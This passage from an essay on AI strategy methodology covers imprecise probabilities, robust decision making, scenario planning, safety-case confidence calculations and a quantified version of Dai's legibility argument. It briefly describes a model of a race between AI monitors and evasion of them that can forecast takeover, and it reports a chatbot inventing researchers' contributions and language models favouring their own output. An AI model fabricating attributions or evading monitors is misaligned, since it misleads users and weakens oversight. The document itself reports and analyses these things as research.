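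The winning essay accepts imprecise probabilities and tries to get more guidance out of them. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, uses random choices to rule options out. To see how this works, add a half-measure to the government's options, with an expected value of 0.89 − 0.30p. It beats the limits when p is 20% and beats having no limits when p is 60%, so maximality permits it when the three options are the only ones. Now suppose the government could also toss a coin between limits and no limits. The coin toss is worth

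0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15p) + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.45p) = 0.90 − 0.30p

which is 0.01 more than the half-measure at every probability. The half-measure is therefore a bad choice, and someone has justified an impartial preference after all. Thornley doesn't advise governments to toss coins. His rule is to choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one of the probabilities.

According to *Results*, one judge found the argument neat but thought being best under one probability is very thin support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that would favour leaving to campaign for a pause. In the government's case, Thornley's rule rules out the half-measure but doesn't choose between limits and no limits.

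Magnus Vinding, who also shared second place, proposed degrees of preference. Maximality can switch from a firm verdict to none because a single distribution disagrees with all the others. His example of a graded rule divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the government, the midpoints are 0.79 and 0.77, so the score is

(0.79 − 0.77) / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.17

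which is a mild preference for limits. DiGiovanni objected that the ends of the ranges are too vague for such a calculation. Here the preference reverses if the advisers lower their upper limit for p from 60% to 45%. In this example, comparing midpoints also gives the same ranking as assuming that p is exactly 40%, so the rule brings back the single number that the advisers couldn't defend.

### Robust decision making

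Policy analysts faced similar problems long before this debate. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation published a method for planning a century or more ahead, now known as robust decision making. Analysts using it start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas most analysts first agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy.

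Analysts and decision-makers list the available policies, the uncertain factors and the measures of success, and build a simulation that connects them. A computer tests each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, chosen to cover the range of possibilities rather than to match a forecast. The analysts then use a statistical search to find the conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and run the simulation again. The decision-makers wait until the end to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

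A water agency east of Los Angeles used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency could then prepare for that specific danger by starting some measures at once and keeping others ready in case signs of it appeared.

Analysts often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any listed policy would have achieved there. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies it to AI policy, with invented scores out of 100 and regrets in brackets:

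| Policy | Alignment easy, rivals cooperate | Alignment easy, rivals race | Alignment hard, rivals cooperate | Alignment hard, rivals race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 95 (0) | 85 (0) | 45 (40) | 25 (20) | 40 |
| Fixed limits | 80 (15) | 55 (30) | 85 (0) | 45 (0) | 30 |
| Adjustable limits | 85 (10) | 75 (10) | 75 (10) | 40 (5) | 10 |

If only the first two policies are available, the rule selects fixed limits. They fail worst when alignment is easy and rivals race ahead, so the analysts design limits that the government can relax if rivals refuse to join and safety tests go well. This policy performs close to the best option in all four futures, though it isn't the best in any of them.

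A weakness of the rule is that regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that scores 100 when alignment is easy and rivals race, and 10 in every other future. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the largest regret of fixed limits to 45 and leaves that of no limits at 40. A government choosing between those two would now switch from fixed limits to no limits because of an option it had rejected.

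Robust decision making also needs a simulation that reproduces the important mechanisms. Water engineers have rainfall records and well-tested models of rivers and aquifers. The nearest equivalents for AI, such as models that forecast AI's takeover of AI research, give results that depend heavily on judgment. A computer can also vary only the factors that somebody has put into the program, however many futures it tests. The method therefore deals well with imprecise probabilities but only partly with unawareness.

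### Scenarios for AI

In scenario planning, which requires no simulation, planners describe several plausible futures and consider how each strategy would do in all of them. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends this method as a complement to forecasting because experts and forecasters have disagreed so much about AI.

The simplest set of scenarios varies one factor. The economist Anton Korinek used three scenarios, in which artificial general intelligence arrives in about five years, in about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future. Anthropic did the same for the difficulty of making AI safe, with an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case. Its research on testing AI systems has a different use in each case. In the optimistic case, the tests would show that a system is safe, and in the pessimistic case, they would help convince others that the problem can't be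 solved.

Combining Korinek's three cases with Anthropic's three gives nine scenarios. Convergence Analysis explains that planners who examine each factor separately will miss preferences that depend on the combination. For example, someone might generally prefer a late arrival but prefer an early one if safety is easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

The number of combinations of factors soon becomes unmanageable. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops, using factors such as the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. These factors produce 486 combinations, so they assessed most of the factors one at a time. Kyle Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with a total of 47 possible values, which allow 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts about each factor and used a computational method to find combinations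 of compatible values, ending with four scenarios.

More recent work has assigned probabilities to scenarios, as the LEAP panel did for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Policymakers then have a set of futures to prepare for and a rough idea of how likely each one is, but they still have to work out how each policy would perform in them.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) suggests that workshops, scenarios and role-plays may be the most promising tools for thinking about the future of AI, provided they are realistic and draw on data. His survey led to Intelligence Rising, a strategic role-playing game about AI. He doesn't expect any tool to predict the future reliably, but thinks such exercises can help people consider a wider range of futures and be less surprised by what happens. A player acting for a rival company may try something that no analyst had listed,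 so role-play addresses unawareness more directly than a simulation does. However, nobody can tell how much the players have also failed to imagine.

### Where the judgments of likelihood go

Nobody can plan for every future, so planners leave out those they consider too unlikely. Minimax regret ignores these scenarios and counts the rest fully. If a planner removes the future in which alignment is hard and rivals cooperate, because she thinks cooperation is improbable, the largest regret from setting no limits falls from 40 to 20, and that policy now beats fixed limits. Her judgment of likelihood has changed the decision, even though the table contains no probabilities.

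The four scenarios that Kilian and colleagues chose also contain such judgments, since they represent clusters of expert forecasts. Convergence Analysis proposed scenario planning because those forecasts are unreliable, but it says the result is only as predictive as the forecasts behind it. It also accepts that few strategies will work in every scenario, and that planners will then have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

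Robust decision making handles this better because analysts consider likelihood openly, and only once it can affect the choice. If rivals are equally likely to race or cooperate, whether or not alignment is hard, adjustable limits have the highest expected score when the probability that alignment is hard is between about 31% and 63%. Below that range, no limits would be better, and above it, fixed limits would be. Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 58% for roughly this question would both lead to adjustable limits, so they would not need to settle their disagreement before acting. Garfinkel's 15% would lead to no limits, and Lifland's 75% to fixed limits.

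## When to move from qualitative to formal analysis

In that example, the choice between fixed and adjustable limits depended on the probability that alignment is hard. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could estimate roughly the same probability only because somebody had first written down what "hard" meant. People have long disagreed about how much of this verbal work has to come before numbers are useful. In 2012, Muehlhauser said that a qualitative stage normally comes first.

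### Three views about timing

The best historical support for Muehlhauser comes from physics. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made this central claim in a 1961 essay on measurement: "To discover quantitative regularity one must normally know what regularity one is seeking" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). Physicists must also design their instruments for that regularity, and even then they may struggle to get consistent results.

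Kuhn joked that no experiment gives quite the expected number. Physicists therefore have to decide how close is close enough, as Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*. In Kuhn's time, people who measured the wavelengths of light wanted the first six or eight digits to match, while people who calculated the brightness of stars often accepted an error of a factor of ten.

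In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge compared three measurements of the speed of light. Albert Michelson's rotating mirror had given 299,796 km/s, with an error of 4, and two other methods had given 299,700 and 299,710, each with an error of 30. Theory allowed only one speed of light, so somebody had probably underestimated an error. Birge went back to the original data for the third figure and corrected it to 299,790, with an error of 10. The modern value is about 299,792. Nobody can do the same with experts' 3% estimate of the risk of extinction by AI and superforecasters' 0.38%, because neither is based on measurements and no theory connects them to the risk.

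Kuhn's history therefore supports Muehlhauser about the order of the stages, but gives no reason to expect the second stage to arrive.

Others want rough numbers from the start, because people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which US military planners had given a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, but others took it as encouragement.

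A rough model can also show which assumptions matter. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* describes a race between methods of monitoring AI and methods of evading the monitors, and says verbal analysis could not settle the outcome. Modest changes to poorly known inputs switch the model's forecast from safety to takeover, so the forecast is worth little. But the exercise suggested that accidentally building uncooperative systems matters more than how easily those systems can hide.

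Numbers can also mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about its rubber seals in cold weather. Managers relied instead on precise risk estimates that Bloomfield and Rushby consider unjustified.

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an invented probability can be worse than a vague feeling. For example, someone trying to catch a ball does better by running towards it than by working out a probability for each place it might land. He advised against using a non-numerical method to turn a feeling into a number.

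His example was a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers showing that it could not destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives one in a million, or an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives given the world's population at the time.

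Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong. He objected to the speaker's numbers because he thought the speaker would have given the same ones whatever physicists had published. So more research could never have lowered them, although the speaker seemed to suggest that it could. Yudkowsky would have preferred to discuss a general rule of banning any experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake, since people would then think of other experiments and of what would have been lost under such a rule.

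He acknowledged an inconsistency in his own view. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as confidently as he said the collider was safe and be wrong only once. He did not resolve the inconsistency because he thought accuracy mattered more than consistency, but he granted that stating probabilities can help people notice such conflicts.

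The comparison with catching a ball is weaker for strategy than for physics or sport. A player's intuition is good because practice with thousands of balls has corrected it, and Kahneman and Klein required this kind of feedback for trusting intuition. Nobody has had that practice with superintelligence, so intuition about it may be no better than invented numbers. The theorems behind expected value do not settle whether to write numbers down either. *The Bayesian Mindset*, from Cold Takes, points out that they require people to act as if they had probabilities, not to write any down.

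These views conflict less if we ask what the number is for, because multiplying rough figures to find out which one matters is different from acting on the result.

### How the climate panel chooses between words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has hundreds of authors who need to describe uncertainty consistently. The guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for them in 2010 separates confidence from likelihood. Authors rate confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in terms such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%).

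Authors use as much precision as the evidence supports and no more. The last column below applies the rule to AI:

| What the authors know | What they report | A comparable question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or nobody understands the process well | The evidence and the level of agreement, in words | Whether a proposed answer to a philosophical problem is right |
| Only the direction of an effect | The direction, with a level of confidence | How far a cap on computing power would delay automated AI research |
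| A rough size or a range | The range and the reasons for it, with a probability if possible | How much AI now speeds up research at a leading company |
| Enough to estimate probabilities | A likelihood or a full distribution | The best score on an existing test next year |

The panel's 2021 report used different levels of precision for different parts of one forecast. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It also said that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice-sheet collapse well enough, but it gave that figure low confidence and no probability. An engineer could use both statements by building a sea wall for a one-metre rise on foundations strong enough for a two-metre rise.

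Readers can misinterpret words for probability, as they did with "fair chance". David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of the panel's sentences took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

The panel also has advantages that strategists lack, including thousands of studies and well-tested physics. Its rule governs how to report a finding, and someone who has to act still needs some view of the outcomes to which the panel assigned no probability. But the rule shows that a field doesn't have to become quantitative all at once. Strategists could give a probability distribution for next year's test scores and only the direction of a law's effect.

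### Calculating confidence in a safety argument

Safety engineers have tried to calculate how much confidence a design deserves, which is close to what Dai asked for in 2012. In several industries, including offshore oil and railways in Britain, operators write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system will work safely in a given setting. An assessor then decides whether the argument is good enough.

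Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods of calculating how much confidence an assurance argument deserves. Five used Bayesian networks, and most of the others used alternatives to ordinary probability that treat doubt and disbelief separately. Only two of the twelve had been assessed empirically. For most, the inventors had offered a single example in which the answer looked sensible.

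Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reproduced the examples for ten methods. They then looked for cases in which a method gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. They changed the inventors' own examples where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a method.

One of those nine methods calculates confidence that a computation is correct by averaging confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets that specification. Suppose both count equally, the proof is perfect and scores 1, and the specification describes the wrong task and scores 0. The average is 0.5, but the answer should be close to 0, because a perfect proof that software does the wrong thing is no reason to trust it. Dai feared the same failure in a Friendly AI team.

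A method with a known counterexample might still do better on average than an assessor's unaided judgment, but its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show this, not just more worked examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier proposed multiplying the confidence in each part of the argument. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the result is always very low in a large argument and hardly depends on what the argument is. Suppose tests give 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, and a separate analysis of its code gives 80%. Multiplying gives 72%, which is less than the tests gave alone. But a fault would have to escape both checks, so confidence should be at least 90%. If the two checks fail independently, it is

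1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%

Multiplication would be right if the tests covered one half of the program and the analysis covered the other, since both halves have to be safe. The correct formula therefore depends on why the argument has two parts, which people have to work out in words. In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, that reason determines the formula. They check the logic first, then look for objections, and calculate confidence only at the end, mainly to decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They show that the method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway wanted experiments, which are a higher standard.

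### The predictions of 2012

Muehlhauser expected quantitative work to follow the qualitative stage, and for some questions it has, including both of the sub-problems he named. Economists use growth equations to model how an AI might improve itself, and forecasters extrapolate performance curves, although they use the length of tasks that AI can complete instead of the hardware data he had in mind. Carlsmith's six probabilities came seven years after Bostrom's book, but the stages weren't as orderly as Muehlhauser suggested, since his own institute had released The Uncertain Future before either work.

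Dai correctly predicted that the considerations would, at best, need a variety of new methods. Task lengths, conditional trees and the rule for timing a launch have almost nothing in common, and nobody has combined them into one analysis. He also thought that a large fraction of the considerations might not be quantifiable until the Singularity, and nobody has yet quantified his own example. He returned to it thirteen years later in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), arguing that a small team could never have been confident enough to launch a Friendly AI, so MIRI's plan of about 2013 was pointless if the team was cautious and reckless otherwise. He gave four more arguments against the plan, including that it would have concentrated power and that it inspired rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI, but he did not quantify any of the five.

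The replies show that hindsight has helped little. One commenter considered MIRI's public warnings about the danger separately from its attempt to build Friendly AI, and could not say whether the warnings had done more good than harm. He also doubted Dai's old preference for enhancing human intelligence, because more geniuses might speed up dangerous and protective research equally. People have been arguing about enhancement since at least 2008, and they still don't agree even on whether it would help or hurt on balance.

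The questions that have gained data mostly concern things AI companies produce in large numbers, such as new models, test results and revenue. Researchers can measure these every few months and see how wrong their forecasts were. They can't measure the effect of an intervention this way, because they would need to see the same world without it. Nor can they measure how far they are from solving a philosophical problem when they disagree about what would count as a solution.

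Sometimes estimating the size of an effect shows that its direction doesn't matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that the effect of safety concerns on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If a policy might lengthen or shorten America's lead by a week, but its other effects amount to months, there is no need to work out which.

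### A recent argument without numbers

Dai's best-known recent argument about strategy is also qualitative. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until it is solved. They may go ahead despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that safety researchers should prioritize making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

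Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter, replying to a similar objection, said that present systems aren't very dangerous, so leaders' behaviour now may be a poor guide to how they will act later. Dai answered that his argument still applies to whichever problems would actually delay a release.

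None of the comments turns the argument into a calculation, and no numerical version seems to have appeared since. A simple one is easy to write. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project on a legible problem would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if leaders release the AI regardless. If they would wait for a solution, somebody will solve the problem before release anyway, and the project only brings the release forward by a month. A month's extra work on illegible problems would have lowered the risk by 0.1 points. If h is the probability that leaders wait, the project's net reduction in risk is

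0.2 × (1 − h) − 0.1 × h

The project is worthwhile if h is below two-thirds. It lowers the risk by 0.14 points when h is 20% and raises the risk by 0.07 points when h is 90%.

The formula shows that Dai's positive advice also depends on h, because explaining hidden problems to leaders achieves little if they seldom wait. It is also easy to add an objection that Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. If this lowers the risk by another 0.1 points whatever leaders do, the total becomes 0.3 × (1 − h), and the project can never do harm. John Wentworth suggested a change in the other direction, because he thinks progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. His example was training models on human ratings of their answers.

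Researchers could gather evidence about h, for instance by counting how often companies have postponed a release because of an unsolved safety problem. It would be much harder to estimate how quickly a month's work reduces dangers that few people can see. The calculation therefore shows where the disagreement lies but does not resolve it, and an effect of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the answer.

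### What AI assistance changes

In 2012 Muehlhauser set aside his large probability tree partly because building it would have taken too much work. AI can now do much of that work. A strategist can ask a language model to program a simulation, vary its inputs and find historical frequencies, and Meyer's program can draft a network from a text.

Choosing what to model is harder to delegate. A language model asked to analyse a strategic question may reuse familiar ideas, stop at its first attempt, or miss the most important point. Language models also tend to favour their own output when comparing it with other work.

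Such weaknesses would matter more in strategy than in mathematics, where AI has proved famous conjectures. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a strategic analysis omits a consideration that would reverse its conclusion. Dai gives an example under his post on legibility. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to comment on the discussion, and it described a contribution from Christiano, who had not taken part. After Dai corrected it, the model invented arguments by three other well-known researchers. Dai found this funny, sad and "rather insightful". This is one case from a 2025 model, and current models are much better, but it shows that an analysis of strategy can be interesting even when it gets basic facts wrong.

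Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand the problems he can't explain to policymakers. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, he says this depends on whether AI becomes competent at philosophy. He has since added a similar worry that AI may be as bad at strategy as humans are, relative to its technical ability. Training AI to be better at strategy would also be risky, because a dangerous system could use the same skill.

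Models can now be built quickly, which is a reason to start formalising earlier, since a failed sketch takes an afternoon rather than a year. But this also makes it easier to produce what Graydon and Holloway, quoting other safety researchers, call "superficially plausible nonsense". An AI that favours its own work shouldn't be the only reviewer of a model it built.

### When a model is worth trusting

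Before relying on a calculation, a strategist can check that its variables are defined clearly enough for two people who know the same facts to give them the same values. The length of task that an AI can complete meets this standard because METR specifies the tasks and the success rate. Whether a problem is "illegible" does not, because it may be obvious to one company's leaders and obscure to another's. Researchers could instead count the releases that companies have postponed, though this would lose some of the term's meaning.

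The analyst should also know more about the inputs than about the conclusion. She can check this by asking what observation would change each number, as Yudkowsky's complaint about the collider suggests. For example, evidence about postponed releases would change h. If the only thing she can think of that would change an input is changing her mind about the conclusion, she is using the calculation only to restate her opinion.

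The structure should be stable enough that reasonable people who arranged the same considerations differently would get similar answers. Graydon and Holloway recommend trying extreme cases, such as an argument with one worthless part. An analyst can also add the most plausible missing effect, as with Christiano's objection, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, collecting better figures for the original inputs is premature.

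Finally, at least one plausible result of the analysis should change someone's decision. Before refining an estimate, the decision-maker can calculate the value at which the decision switches and check whether the true figure could lie on either side of it. In the original version of Dai's argument, the threshold for h is 67%. A funder who believes that h is between 10% and 30% would therefore support the project and has no reason to pay for a better estimate.

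Few strategic questions pass all four tests:

| Question | Definite variables | Better-known inputs | Stable structure | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI automate coding? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only with a model of what to do with the time |
| How long should people wait before launching a superintelligence? | Mostly | No, because nobody knows how fast the risk would fall | Only after they agree whose lives count | Yes |
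| Should a funder support work on legible problems? | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| How confident can a small team be in its design? | Yes | No, because nobody knows how often an unsafe design would pass every check | Yes, if safe designs always pass | Yes |

A model that fails one of these tests can still show which input matters or where two people disagree. Its builder should publish that finding without the final probability, because readers will remember the probability. On the climate panel's scale, this means reporting a direction or a rough size when the evidence supports nothing more precise.
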